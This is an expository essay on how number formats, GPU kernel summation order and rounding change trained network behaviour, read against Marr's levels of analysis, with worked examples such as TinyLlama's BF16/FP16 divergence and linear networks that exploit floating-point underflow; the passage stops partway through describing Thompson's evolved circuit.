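# Implementation details that change neural network behaviour, and whether levels of analysis are independent

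## Levels of description and how a trained network runs on a machine

A trained neural network consists of many numbers, called weights, and a procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. Researchers usually describe it as a mathematical function or an algorithm, and they treat the computer that runs it as replaceable because any machine that does the arithmetic correctly should give the same answer. Real computers do the arithmetic approximately. They store each number in a small, fixed number of bits, round most results, and add long lists of numbers in whatever grouping uses the processor efficiently. How much these details change a network's behaviour is primarily an engineering question. It also bears on the older question, from cognitive science and philosophy, of whether we can explain what a system computes, and by what steps, without looking at the machinery that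 carries out those steps.

In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave 100 arithmetic word problems from GSM8K, a standard benchmark, to TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat, a language model with 1.1 billion weights. They ran every problem twice on the same graphics processor, with the same prompt. At each step the program chose the piece of text that the model scored highest, so no choice was random. The runs differed only in the 16-bit format the machine used to store and process numbers, which was BF16 in one run and FP16 in the other. The two runs produced different text on 59 of the 100 problems.

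Randomness in the machine does not explain this difference, because repeated runs within one format agreed bit for bit, with or without the settings that force the software to behave deterministically. Yet the two runs that differed would look identical if written out as mathematics. To say where the difference lies, we need terms that separate the mathematics from the machine.

### Marr's three levels

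The most widely used vocabulary of this kind comes from the neuroscientist David Marr. He and Tomaso Poggio proposed four levels in 1976, and Marr reduced them to three in his book *Vision* (1982). He meant them to apply to any system that processes information, whether a brain or a machine.

The computational level covers what the system computes and why. Despite its name, it has nothing to do with computers. The algorithmic level covers the representations the system uses and the steps it performs on them. The implementational level covers the physical machinery that carries out those steps.

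Marr illustrated the levels with a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds prices. Addition is the right operation, rather than multiplying or taking the largest price, because it meets two expectations people have of a bill. The total should not depend on the order in which goods are rung up, and paying for the goods in two separate piles should cost the same as paying for them together. The algorithmic level covers how the register represents prices, for instance as decimal or binary digits, and how it adds them, for instance from the rightmost digit with a carry to the left. The implementational level covers the physical parts, such as toothed wheels in an old register and transistors in a new one. A register that charges tax on untaxed goods has a fault at the computational level even if every wheel turns as it should, and inspecting the wheels alone would not reveal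 it.

Philosophers use the term "multiple realizability" to mean that a theory at one level can be carried out in more than one way at the level below. For example, wheels and transistors can carry out the same procedure, and several procedures can produce the same total. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates this with the task of choosing the option that has the highest expected value. A system could calculate every expected value and compare them, follow a rule of thumb and take the option with the best payoff in the most likely outcome, or imagine a few possible outcomes and average them. The rule of thumb will sometimes pick a different option from the full calculation, so the two procedures compute "the same function" only approximately in this example.

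How closely each level must match the one above it is an open question in the field. The encyclopedia entry discusses whether an algorithm must compute the function above it exactly or only approximately, and whether a physical system must implement the algorithm exactly, since its representations may have limited precision. The entry is concerned with neurons, but a 16-bit number format also limits precision. Marr regarded the levels as only loosely coupled. Whether that holds when the machine only approximates the algorithm depends on how the approximation affects behaviour.

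### A language model at the three levels

Hamrick and Mohamed (2020) applied the scheme to four machine-learning cases in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*. One is the convolutional network, which recognises images by passing the same small filters over every part of a picture. Its computational goal is to turn spatial data into a compact description that stays the same when an object shifts position. Its architecture, the arrangement of its parts, is at the algorithmic level. The implementational level covers how to run the convolution on an ordinary processor or on one or more graphics processing units (GPUs), and what to do when the weights do not fit into memory. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes their scheme for networks in general in a similar way, placing architecture and learning procedure at the algorithmic level and GPUs at the implementational level.

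Hamrick and Mohamed draw the line between these levels differently for DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games by trial and error. They place the rule for updating estimates of future reward at the algorithmic level and move the network's architecture down to the implementational level, together with the optimizer, which adjusts the weights. They do this deliberately, because the network in DQN is one component of a game-playing agent. They recommend "zooming" in and out, so that a part which implements a larger system can also have three levels of its own. They expect readers to disagree with some of their placements and welcome this because it brings assumptions into the open.

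Because of this flexibility, the claim that implementation does not matter is unclear unless we know which system it is about and where that system's implementation begins. Hamrick and Mohamed, for example, treat DQN's architecture as part of its implementation. If a different architecture played Atari better, that would be evidence against the claim under their division, but it would not test whether GPUs matter.

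A trained language model can be described at the three levels in a way that fits Hamrick and Mohamed's treatment of the convolutional network. At the computational level, the model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text, because its developers trained it to predict text and, in most cases, to give useful replies. The algorithmic level contains the architecture, the weights, the learning procedure that produced the weights, and the way the system divides text into units. The implementational level contains the number formats, the programs that carry out each operation, the order in which those programs add numbers, the number of requests that share a processor, and the processor itself. Much of this level is software, which is consistent with Hamrick and Mohamed's definition of implementation as the way a system works "either physically or in software".

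Number formats are the hardest to place in this division. Marr put representations at the algorithmic level, and BF16 is a representation of numbers. The argument for placing it lower is that the equations defining a network are written in real numbers and don't specify how many digits a machine keeps. Engineers also treat the format this way. Du and colleagues describe how websites distribute a single file of weights, which the serving software converts to BF16 or FP16 depending on a default setting or an operator's choice. Nobody involved thinks the conversion creates a new algorithm. Someone could consistently insist that the format belongs to the algorithm, but they would then have to say that the two TinyLlama runs executed different algorithms, and that a default setting in a software library determines which algorithm a user gets.

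### From prompt to output

A prompt reaches the computer as a string of characters. A program called the tokenizer divides the string into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. TinyLlama's vocabulary has 32,000 entries, while Qwen2.5-3B, another small model, has a vocabulary of 151,936.

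Each token number then selects one row from a table of learned values. This row, the token's embedding, is a vector, which in TinyLlama is a list of 2,048 numbers. The machine handles only vectors and matrices for the rest of the calculation.

The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 22 of them in TinyLlama. Each layer calculates a correction and adds it to the vector that came in:

new vector = old vector + correction(old vector)

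Two blocks produce the correction. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens by forming a weighted sum of vectors that the layer has calculated for them. The feed-forward block multiplies the vector by large matrices, with a simple non-linear function in between. Before each block, a normalization step divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, which keeps the numbers from growing or shrinking without limit.

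Nearly all of the work is matrix multiplication. A layer of TinyLlama contains seven multiplications by stored weight matrices, and the model ends with one more, which makes 155 in all. That last matrix, the output projection, has one row for every entry in the vocabulary. Multiplying it by the final vector h gives each vocabulary entry v a score, its logit:

logit(v) = W(v,1)·h(1) + W(v,2)·h(2) + … + W(v,2048)·h(2048)

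A single logit is therefore a sum of 2,048 products, and the full set of logits for one step takes about 65.5 million products. Each of the 155 multiplications consists of sums like this one. The sums matter more than the products below because the formula above specifies which terms to add but not how the machine groups them.

To turn logits into probabilities, the software raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so the results add up to one. It can then draw the next token at random according to these probabilities, which is how most chat services produce varied replies. Greedy decoding instead always takes the token with the highest logit. Users of commercial interfaces usually request it by setting the temperature parameter to zero. Mathematically, greedy decoding is deterministic, because the weights and the prompt determine the logits, and the logits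 determine which token is chosen.

The software appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one. It stores some intermediate results from earlier tokens in the key-value cache, so that only the newest token has to pass through the layers. Generation stops when the model produces a special end token or reaches a length limit, which Du and colleagues set at 256 tokens for their main experiments. Because each chosen token becomes part of the input to all later steps, two runs that differ in one token have slightly different inputs from then on.

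### Kernels and batches

A GPU contains many cores that work at the same time. A kernel is a program that carries out one operation on the GPU, such as a matrix multiplication, and running a layer means launching a series of kernels one after another. The author of a kernel must decide whatever the mathematical definition of the operation leaves unspecified, including how to divide a sum among the cores.

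*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, uses the example of adding 100 numbers. One core can add them all in sequence, or five cores can add twenty each before a final step combines the five partial sums. In ordinary arithmetic, both methods give the same total, so they differ only in speed.

A matrix multiplication kernel usually divides the table of results into rectangular tiles and assigns each tile to a core, which computes every sum in its tile in full. This works well when there are many tiles, but a 1,024 by 1,024 result divided into 128 by 128 tiles gives work to only 64 cores, too few to keep a GPU busy. The kernel may then split the individual sums as well, so that two or more cores each add up part of a sum and combine their results at the end. In a transformer, the operations that involve long sums are matrix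 multiplication, attention and normalization, and the kernel's author has this kind of choice in each of them.

A batch is a group of requests that a server processes together. Servers use batches because loading a large weight matrix from memory takes time, and once it is loaded, the GPU can apply it to many requests in little extra time. In the mathematics, each request in a batch is a separate row of a matrix, and the result for one row does not depend on the others. On a GPU, the number of rows helps determine which plan a kernel follows, which can change how it groups the sums. Batching played no part in the TinyLlama case, where the model handled one prompt at a time.

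### Floating-point formats

Whether the grouping of a sum can matter depends on how the machine writes numbers down. Neural networks use floating-point numbers, the binary counterpart of scientific notation. A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent and a fraction, and for ordinary values it stands for

± 1.fraction × 2^exponent

The exponent sets the scale, and the fraction supplies the digits. Both have a fixed length, so each format can represent only a limited set of numbers, and the machine must round any result that falls between two of them. The gap between neighbouring numbers doubles at every power of two, so the numbers are dense near zero and sparser further away.

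| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Spacing just above 1 | Spacing between 256 and 512 | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 0.00000012 | 0.00003 | about 3.4 × 10^38 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 0.00098 | 0.25 | 65,504 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 0.0078 | 2 | about 3.4 × 10^38 |

All three formats also use one bit for the sign. FP32 was long the usual choice for scientific work and takes twice the memory of the other two. FP16 and BF16 divide their 16 bits differently. BF16 covers practically the whole range of FP32 but has a short fraction, equivalent to between two and three decimal digits. FP16 has three more fraction bits, so its worst relative rounding error is eight times smaller, about 0.05 per cent against 0.4 per cent. However, its range is narrower, and any result much above 65,504 has no ordinary FP16 value. When Du and colleagues ran certain Qwen models in FP16,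 the middle layers sometimes produced "not a number", the marker a machine stores when a calculation has no valid result. One would expect this if values exceeded the format's range, though the team hypothesises that it is related to the precision the developers used in training.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates rounding with the number 1.00012. FP32 stores it as roughly 1.00012004. BF16 and FP16 both store it as exactly 1, because 0.00012 is less than half the distance from 1 to the next number either format can represent. In the TinyLlama experiment, the software rounded the weights in this way when it loaded them into BF16 or FP16, and the GPU then rounded the results of the arithmetic in every layer.

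### Why the order of additions matters

Because of rounding, floating-point addition is not associative, so (a + b) + c does not always equal a + (b + c), although the two are always equal in ordinary arithmetic.

BF16 numbers between 256 and 512 lie 2 apart, so the format contains 256 and 258 but not 257. Suppose a machine that rounds to BF16 after every addition has to add 256, 1 and 1. If it begins with 256 + 1, the exact result is 257, halfway between two available numbers. The standard rule for such ties picks the neighbour whose last fraction bit is zero, in this case 256. Adding the remaining 1 leads to the same tie and again to 256. If the machine begins with the two small numbers, it gets 1 + 1 = 2 without any error, and 256 + 2 = 258 is available exactly. So

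(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) = 258.

Adding each 1 to the large number separately left it unchanged after rounding, but adding their sum changed it. The order of the two numbers in a single addition does not matter, since a + b and b + a round to the same value. Only the grouping matters, and a kernel changes the grouping when it divides a sum among cores.

The order of addition can change the total even when the numbers are small. Yuan and colleagues add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16 the total is 1.0078 if the two small terms are added first, and 1 if either is added to the 1 on its own. In FP32 the same two groupings give identical totals, but with 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 the order changes the final bits in both formats. More digits make the discrepancies smaller but do not eliminate them. Thinking Machines took eight numbers whose true sum is zero, shuffled them 10,000 times and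 added them up in Python, which uses 64-bit numbers. The shuffles produced 102 different totals, all very close to zero.

The example with 256 exaggerates the effect in a typical matrix multiplication. Kernels for BF16 matrices usually keep the running total in FP32 and round to BF16 only when they store the finished sum. Grouping the additions differently then changes only the last digits of the FP32 total, and in most cases the stored BF16 value stays the same. Occasionally the total is so close to a rounding boundary that this small change moves it across, and the stored value changes by a full BF16 step. Each token requires 155 matrix multiplications, each producing hundreds or thousands of sums, so even rare changes occur often enough to matter.

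A jump of this kind matters to a reader of the output only if it changes which logit is highest. Yuan and colleagues show this happening in two greedy BF16 runs on the same question, which matched up to a certain token and then diverged. In the first run, "know" had a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" had 43.91. In the second, "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64. Because probabilities are computed from powers of e, the natural logarithm of the ratio between two of them equals the gap between their logits. That gap was 0.125 in the first run and almost zero in the second. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart, so if the logits fell in that range, "know" led in the first run by a single step of the number format.

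## What the independence of levels claims

In the last example, a difference of one step in a number format determined which word the model produced next. Whether this conflicts with Marr's view depends on what he meant by loose coupling. His claim was more cautious than the slogan that hardware does not matter.

### What Marr and Poggio wrote

Marr (1982) described the three levels as "coupled, but only loosely". He accepted that hardware influences the choice of an algorithm. A brain has roughly ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, because nerve fibres grow individually and in three dimensions. Engineers of his day laid wires in little more than two dimensions, so operations that a brain could perform in parallel were often better performed serially on their machines. He called the coupling loose because each level still allows a wide choice, and because explaining each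 level raises issues "rather independent of the other two".

He concluded that "some phenomena may be explained at only one or two" of the levels. His examples include afterimages, such as the spot people see after staring at a light bulb, which come mainly from the physical mechanisms of vision. Another is that people can match any colour with a mixture of three primaries, mainly because the human eye has three types of cone. He contrasted these with the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations. The explanation must include a neural circuit with two stable states, but few people would accept an explanation that left out the two solid shapes the drawing could depict.

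Marr's position therefore allows implementation details to affect behaviour. If only the number format explains some odd output of a language model, that output is comparable to an afterimage and consistent with his position.

The earlier version of Marr and Poggio's scheme, in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (1976), had four levels, which they called "nearly independent": the computation, the algorithms, the mechanisms an algorithm is committed to, and the hardware that realises those mechanisms. In a working paper of the same year, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr gave adders, multipliers and memories as examples of mechanisms, and transistors and neurons as examples of components. His example of the scheme was the Fourier transform, which separates a signal into its frequencies. Someone with fast digital memory, adders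 and multipliers will use the fast Fourier transform, a serial algorithm, while someone with a laser and photographic plates will use an optical one. Both algorithms compute the same thing, but the available mechanisms determine which one makes sense.

The level of mechanisms disappeared as a separate level in 1982. A floating-point adder or a kernel would naturally have belonged there, since both lie between the equations of a network and the transistors of a GPU.

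### Behavioural independence

Marr's remarks can support three claims that need different evidence. Behavioural independence is the claim that the same algorithm behaves the same on any adequate implementation. Explanatory independence is the claim that we can explain one level without facts about the levels below it. Independence in discovery is the claim that researchers can look for and judge algorithms without considering the available hardware.

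Different implementations of a computation on real machines can't be expected to give exactly the same results. Marr pointed out that the laws of addition hold however people write the numbers or carry out the sum, but a machine that rounds performs a slightly different operation. A cash register that rounded every result to BF16 would charge either 256 or 258 for goods priced at 256, 1 and 1, depending on how the cashier grouped them, which would break Marr's rule about separate piles.

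A usable statement of the claim therefore needs a tolerance. Let f(x) be the result that the network's equations give for an input x in exact real numbers, with the weights fixed. Let f_I(x) be the result on an implementation I, which means a particular number format, set of kernels, batch size and processor. Let d measure the difference in behaviour between two results, and let ε be the largest difference we are willing to ignore. Behavioural independence then says that

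d(f(x), f_I(x)) ≤ ε for every input x in a set X and every implementation I in a set A.

A single input on which one adequate implementation exceeds the tolerance refutes this statement, but how much the refutation matters depends on d and ε. The measure d could be the largest gap between corresponding logits, or 0 when two texts match and 1 when they differ. For a whole benchmark, one would compare overall scores instead of single results. The 59 TinyLlama answers counted as different are those whose text was not identical, so the count doesn't measure whether one format solves more problems than the other.

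The set A needs to be defined just as carefully, because the claim would be true by definition if "adequate" meant "produces the right behaviour". A fair test has to fix A beforehand, for instance by including every format and kernel that engineers accept as a correct way to run the model.

A defender of independence might still try to exclude some cases by calling them changes of algorithm. Marr himself classed the difference between serial and parallel processing as algorithmic, so a kernel that divides a sum among five cores arguably runs a different algorithm from one that adds in sequence. He added that a programmer can rewrite anything parallel in serial form, but a rewritten floating-point sum is certain to give the same total only if it keeps the original grouping. The network's equations do not specify a grouping, and a user who sends the same request twice cannot choose which one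 the server uses. If each grouping counts as a separate algorithm, behavioural independence is easier to defend, but it becomes a much weaker claim about the networks people use.

No digital machine evaluates f exactly, so experimenters usually compare two implementations, I and J. If d obeys the triangle inequality, as ordinary measures of distance do, then

d(f_I(x), f_J(x)) ≤ d(f_I(x), f(x)) + d(f(x), f_J(x)).

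Two implementations that are both within ε of the ideal can differ by at most 2ε. If they differ by more, at least one of them is more than ε from the ideal, but the difference doesn't show which. If the standard is identical text, so that ε is zero, at least one TinyLlama run departed from the exact mathematics on each of the 59 problems. Agreement doesn't prove that both implementations are within ε, because they can make the same error.

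### Multiple realizability and explanatory independence

The main philosophical argument for separating the levels is multiple realizability. In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that pain cannot be identical with one kind of brain state, because creatures with very different nervous systems, such as octopuses, can presumably feel it too. He proposed that pain is a functional state, defined by its causes, its effects and its relations to other states. Jerry Fodor extended the argument to whole sciences in 1974. Economics has laws about money, but coins, banknotes and cheques have no significant physical property in common. A purely physical account of monetary exchange would be a long list of unrelated cases and would obscure the economic law.

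Computers provide cleaner examples. A standard algorithm for tic-tac-toe never loses, and Marr mentions that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built a machine that runs it out of Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set. We can explain why the machine never loses without knowing about its wooden rods.

Multiple realizability, the claim that an algorithm can be carried out in many ways, does not establish explanatory independence, the claim that explanations at one level never need facts about the level below. An algorithm could have a thousand realizations, each with its own limits that affect what it does, and an explanation of that behaviour might have to mention those limits. The philosopher Mark Povich observes that common arguments for the autonomy of psychology also assume that there are relatively few constraints between neural structure and cognitive function.

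Adding 256, 1 and 1 from left to right gives 258 in FP32 but 256 in BF16. Both formats realize the same procedure, yet we cannot explain the BF16 total without mentioning how many fraction bits BF16 has.

Every fixed-length number format rounds, including FP32. If rounding means that the BF16 machine does not really add, and so does not realize the algorithm, then no digital machine realizes an algorithm defined over the real numbers, and one cannot argue from multiple realizability. One could instead write the rounding into the algorithm, but the explanation would then be algorithmic only because a fact about the machine had been moved up to the algorithmic level. The remaining option is to let a realization make small errors, but then facts about the implementation determine whether the errors stay small in a given case.

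Evidence against explanatory independence would have to show that nobody can correctly answer some upper-level question, such as what task a network performs or what steps it follows, without knowing the number format or the kernel. A network that used its own rounding errors to do useful work would be such a case. Tracing an odd output to rounding is not enough, since Marr allowed physical explanations of physical effects. The TinyLlama result does not so far count as such evidence, because one account of how the model does arithmetic might cover both runs, even where their texts differ.

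Behaviour that varies with the machine can still make the algorithmic level harder to study. Marr noted that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits. He and Poggio concluded, mainly from perception experiments, that the brain does not use their first algorithm for stereo vision. If the implementation also affects which errors appear, those errors are weaker evidence of which algorithm is in use.

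### The mechanist critique and a defence

Mechanists are philosophers of science who hold that explaining a capacity means describing a system's parts, what they do and how they are organised. Piccinini and Craver (2011), in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience*, apply this to functional analysis, which explains a capacity by dividing it into simpler ones. They regard such an analysis as a sketch of a mechanism, which becomes a full mechanistic explanation once someone fills in the structure it omits. In a short post, *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, Piccinini concludes that psychological explanation is not autonomous from neuroscience, because both describe the same mechanisms. Boone and Piccinini (2015), in *The cognitive neuroscience revolution*, present cognitive neuroscience as a break with a tradition that had treated its own explanations as distinct and autonomous.

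Applied to a language model, this view would make the equations a sketch, which the number formats and kernels help to complete. The view concerns when an explanation is complete, so it could be right even if every machine produced identical text. *Explanatory Autonomy of Cognitive Models* (2020) argues against it on the grounds that psychological and neuroscientific models start from different theories, use different basic terms, account for different experimental results and face different tests. That argument could still hold if outputs were found to vary with the hardware. Measurements of how often outputs differ are direct evidence about behavioural independence but only indirect evidence about this dispute.

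Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, accept the mechanist framework but still defend all three levels as perspectives that answer different questions. Their example for the computational level is a group of nerve cells that turns signals about the eye's velocity into signals about its position. The cells compute integration because the change in a real eye's position is the integral of its velocity. That reason is a fact about the eye, so a description of the cells alone would not supply it.

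At the algorithmic level, they point to patterns of organisation that produce the same result with different parts. For example, two components that inhibit each other can act as a switch that needs a strong input to turn on and turns off only when the input falls much lower. Biologists worked this out with computational models of gene regulation. The effect occurs whichever molecules play the two roles, as long as the strengths of the interactions fall within a certain range, which was broad in the models.

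That range plays the same role as the tolerance ε. Whether the parts of an actual system fall within it is a question about implementation. Bechtel and Shagrir concede this, writing that not every implementation satisfies the conditions of the algorithm and that many features of a phenomenon result from implementation details. Their argument is a good reason to keep three kinds of question separate, but it supports behavioural independence only where someone has checked that those conditions hold.

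### Independence in discovery and the 2024 debate

Marr wanted research to begin with the computational level. Near the end of *Vision*, he complained that almost all the early networks proposed for stereo vision computed the wrong thing because nobody had first stated the problem precisely. He thought researchers had wasted years trying to divide images into objects for the same reason, until "a level-one attack" produced the 2½-D sketch, his proposed description of the surfaces visible to a viewer.

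This independence applies to the theory of the task. Marr did not extend it to algorithms, which he expected to depend on the available mechanisms, so independence in discovery is a stronger claim than his. Evidence against the stronger claim would be a case where researchers adopted or dropped an algorithm because of the machines they had, and would have judged it differently on other machines. An algorithm's slowness on a given processor would not count if researchers judged its merit separately from its speed there. Piccinini rejects even the weaker policy. A review of his book *Neurocognitive Mechanisms* quotes him calling for an end to searching for computational explanations of behaviour while paying little attention to neural computation.

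The neuroscientists Jonathan Pillow and Máté Lengyel debated Marr's framework in the *Journal of Physiology* in 2024. Lengyel defended it, and Mueller and Palmer, in *Towards a Computational Model of Reality*, describe his position as pluralistic and building on Marr's insight. Pillow (2024), in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful*, objected first to Marr's preference for the computational level. He argued that starting there has worked for easy problems. In 1948, for example, Lloyd Jeffress proposed how a brain could locate a sound from its arrival times at the two ears, long before there was experimental evidence of such circuits. Pillow thinks this approach has failed for hard problems such as object recognition. He lists the 2½-D sketch, Marr's own example of progress, among the dead ends of computer vision. Systems that learn from large datasets have since overtaken these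 approaches.

He also finds the list of levels arbitrary. Recurrent neural networks, which take their own earlier states as input, could be placed at any of the three. Poggio himself updated the scheme in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised* (2012), and Pillow counts seven levels in the new version, including learning and evolution.

Pillow also doubts that anyone can separate algorithm from implementation in a brain. He quotes the neuroscientist Tony Movshon, who said that anyone who believes the connections between neurons are the computation must conclude that Marr is wrong. Pillow adds that a deep network's architecture and learning rule are often fundamental to what it can compute. If we place architecture and learning at the algorithmic level, though, this point is about the computational and algorithmic levels and does not show that the processor matters.

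Pillow grants that the separation makes sense for digital computers. His example is sorting, where a textbook can state the problem, compare methods such as quicksort and bubble sort, and cover the machine in another chapter. Sorting suits the point unusually well because a sorting program only compares and moves stored numbers. A computer can do both without rounding, so every correct method puts the same numbers in the same order on every machine. A neural network running on the same computer spends most of its time adding products, which routinely involves rounding.

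Trained networks on digital hardware are therefore a strong test of the separation. Even a critic accepts the separation for this kind of machine, so a failure there could not be explained by the peculiarities of biology. A success would be much weaker evidence about brains, whose physical parts follow no published standard for arithmetic and were not designed to be interchangeable.

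## Networks that use floating-point rounding to compute

Researchers have deliberately built networks that need rounding to do their task, and such networks would count against explanatory independence. The researchers started from linear networks because exact arithmetic strictly limits what a linear network can do. If a linear network exceeds that limit, the machine's arithmetic must be contributing to what it does.

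### Why linear layers collapse into one

A linear layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W and adds a list of constants b, called biases. (Mathematicians would call the layer affine because of the b, but machine-learning researchers usually say linear.) Two such layers in a row give

W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂).

The right-hand side is a single linear layer with matrix W₂W₁ and biases W₂b₁ + b₂. Repeating the step reduces any stack of linear layers to one. Designers therefore put a non-linear activation function between layers, most simply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

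A single linear layer with inputs x and y computes a function of the form f(x, y) = mx + ny + b, so it cannot compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. Any function of this form satisfies f(0,0) + f(1,1) = f(0,1) + f(1,0), since both sides equal m + n + 2b. For XOR, the left side is 0 and the right side is 2.

Collapsing a stack of linear layers into one depends on rules of algebra that floating-point arithmetic breaks. For numbers of ordinary size, the errors affect only the last digits, and the stack still behaves almost exactly like a single layer. Very close to zero, FP32 errors can be much larger relative to the numbers themselves.

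### The gap around zero in FP32

The smallest positive normal FP32 number, min, is 2^-126, or about 1.2 × 10^-38. The next number up is min + 2^-149. The standard also defines denormal numbers, which fill the space between zero and min at the same spacing of 2^-149, but some hardware and software can switch them off. Results smaller than min then underflow to zero, so the gap below min is 2^-126, which is 2^23 times as wide as the gap above it. OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017), a post by Jakob Foerster, gives the factor as 2^20, which appears to be a slip.

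Foerster illustrates the effect with a = 0.4 min, b = 0.5 min and c = 1/min. Adding first gives 0.9 min, which underflows:

(a + b)c = 0 × c = 0, while ac + bc = 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9.

The second result requires a multiplication that accepts inputs smaller than min. If the machine set a and b to zero before multiplying, both sides would be 0. In Foerster's experiment, the machine-learning library TensorFlow had denormals off in its own operations, while cuBLAS, the GPU library that did the matrix multiplications, kept them.

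Another of his examples avoids this complication because all three starting numbers are normal. They are a = 2.5 min, b = −1.6 min and c = min, and their exact total is 1.9 min. Adding a and b first gives 0.9 min, which becomes zero, so the total is min. Adding b and c first gives −0.6 min, which also becomes zero, so the total is 2.5 min.

### A linear network that recognises digits

Foerster used this gap to make a linear network classify MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The network had three linear layers and no activation functions. It took the 784 pixels of an image, passed them through two layers of 512 units, and produced ten scores, one for each digit. The program divided the first layer's results by 2^125, kept the later layers at that scale, and multiplied the final scores by 2^125 to undo the division. In exact arithmetic, this scaling would leave the network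 linear.

Dividing a value v by 2^125 gives a result smaller than min whenever v lies between −0.5 and 0.5. With denormals off, the program therefore applies the following function without any line of code that mentions it:

φ(v) = v if |v| ≥ 0.5, and φ(v) = 0 otherwise.

Adding biases in the later layers has the same effect. A function with a dead zone like this lets a network compute functions that a linear layer cannot. For example, x + y − 2.5φ(0.4x + 0.4y) computes XOR for inputs of 0 or 1. When one input is 1, φ(0.4) = 0, so the total is 1. When both are 1, φ(0.8) = 0.8, so the total is 2 − 2 = 0.

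Backpropagation, the usual way of calculating how each weight affects the error, could not easily find weights that use the dead zone. It applies a derivative rule to each operation and multiplies the results together, and those rules describe exact arithmetic. The rule for dividing by 2^125 always gives a slope of 1/2^125, even where underflow has made the true slope zero. The rules also do not account for the jump at the edge of the dead zone.

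Foerster instead trained the network with evolution strategies. This method tries many small random changes to the weights, runs the program with each one, and moves the weights in the directions that improved the score. If θ is the list of weights, ε₁ to εₙ are random directions and σ is the size of the changes, the estimated gradient is

(1/nσ) × [score(θ + σε₁)·ε₁ + … + score(θ + σεₙ)·εₙ].

Each score comes from actually running the program, so underflow influences the estimate like any other part of the calculation.

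The network trained this way classified over 99 per cent of the training images and 96.7 per cent of the test images correctly. With backpropagation, the linear network reached 94 and 92 per cent. The two networks differed in training method as well as in the scale of their numbers, but better training by evolution strategies probably doesn't explain the gap. A linear network is equivalent to one 784 by 10 matrix and ten biases however it is trained, and linear classifiers typically score about 92 per cent on the MNIST test images. The best possible linear classifier might do slightly better than the one backpropagation found, because backpropagation reduces a smooth measure of error and doesn't count mistakes directly, but this is unlikely to account for a drop in test errors from 8 per cent to 3.3.

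A more direct check would be to run the evolved weights with denormals switched on everywhere, which would change neither the weights nor the written equations. The post reports no such run, but its result can be estimated. Denormals are 2^-149 apart, or 2^-24 (about 0.00000006) in the network's original units, so the dead zone between −0.5 and 0.5 would practically disappear. The network would become almost linear and could do no better than the best linear classifier. It might do much worse, because training selected its weights for a different function.

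Including φ in the network as an activation function would restore an algorithmic explanation, but the reason to include it comes from how TensorFlow's developers compiled their library.

### Networks built on half-precision rounding

Underflow occurs only with extremely small numbers, but ordinary rounding can also supply the missing non-linearity. Tom Murphy VII demonstrated this in *GradIEEEnt half decent*, published in the Association for Computational Heresy's *A Record of the Proceedings of SIGBOVIK 2023* (2023). SIGBOVIK is a humorous computer-science conference, and Murphy presents the project as a belated reply to a professor who had taught him that activation functions must be non-linear, but the arithmetic is real. He used FP16 (half precision) and only addition and multiplication by constants.

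His simplest function is f(x) = x + 128 − 128, which in exact arithmetic leaves x unchanged. FP16 numbers between 128 and 256 are 0.125 apart, so an input between 0 and 1 is rounded to a multiple of 0.125. Just below 128 the spacing is 0.0625, so an input between −1 and 0 is rounded to a multiple of 0.0625. The graph is a staircase, which is non-linear but awkward for gradient training because its slope is zero on every step and undefined at every jump.

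Murphy found a better function, which he called grad1, by multiplying x by 1 − 1/2048 five hundred times and then once by 1.3232421875, to bring f(1) back to 1. The constant 1 − 1/2048 is the largest FP16 number below 1. In exact arithmetic, multiplying by it shrinks x by one part in 2,048. For most numbers, that is more than half the distance to the next FP16 number down but less than the whole distance, so rounding makes the reduction exactly one step. At a power of two, the reduction is already exactly one step. Five hundred multiplications therefore move x down 500 places in the list of FP16 numbers, unless x is so small that rounding returns it unchanged. When x starts at 1, they reduce it to 1 − 500/2048, or 0.755859375, whereas exact arithmetic gives about 0.7833.

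The steps halve in size whenever the shrinking number passes a power of two, so how far x falls depends on where it starts. After the final multiplication, the graph is made up of nearly straight segments whose slopes alternate between about 1.3 and 0.66. In exact arithmetic, it would be a single line with a slope of 1.0365.

The segments have usable slopes, so Murphy could give the training program a derivative that described the rounded function and use gradient descent. FP16 has only 65,536 possible values, so he could store the function in a 131,072-byte table during training instead of repeating 501 multiplications each time. A short web article, *Non-linearities in floating point arithmetic*, reports his conclusion that a network can be trained this way but gives no scores.

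Murphy's method shows that the obstacle in Foerster's experiment was the derivative rules, not gradient descent itself. His networks also work with numbers of ordinary size, between −1 and 1, but they depend just as much on how the program runs. Many compilers have a "fast-math" option that rearranges expressions as if arithmetic were exact. Murphy had to forbid this option because it could replace the 501 multiplications with one, making the activation function a straight line.

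### A circuit that depended on its chip

Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit is an older and more extreme case, though it used neither a neural network nor floating-point numbers. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes work from 1996 on a field-programmable gate array, a chip with logic cells and connections that users can reconfigure by loading new settings. Thompson used a genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the best candidates in each generation. He tested each candidate by loading it onto the physical chip and measuring its performance, rather than simulating it.

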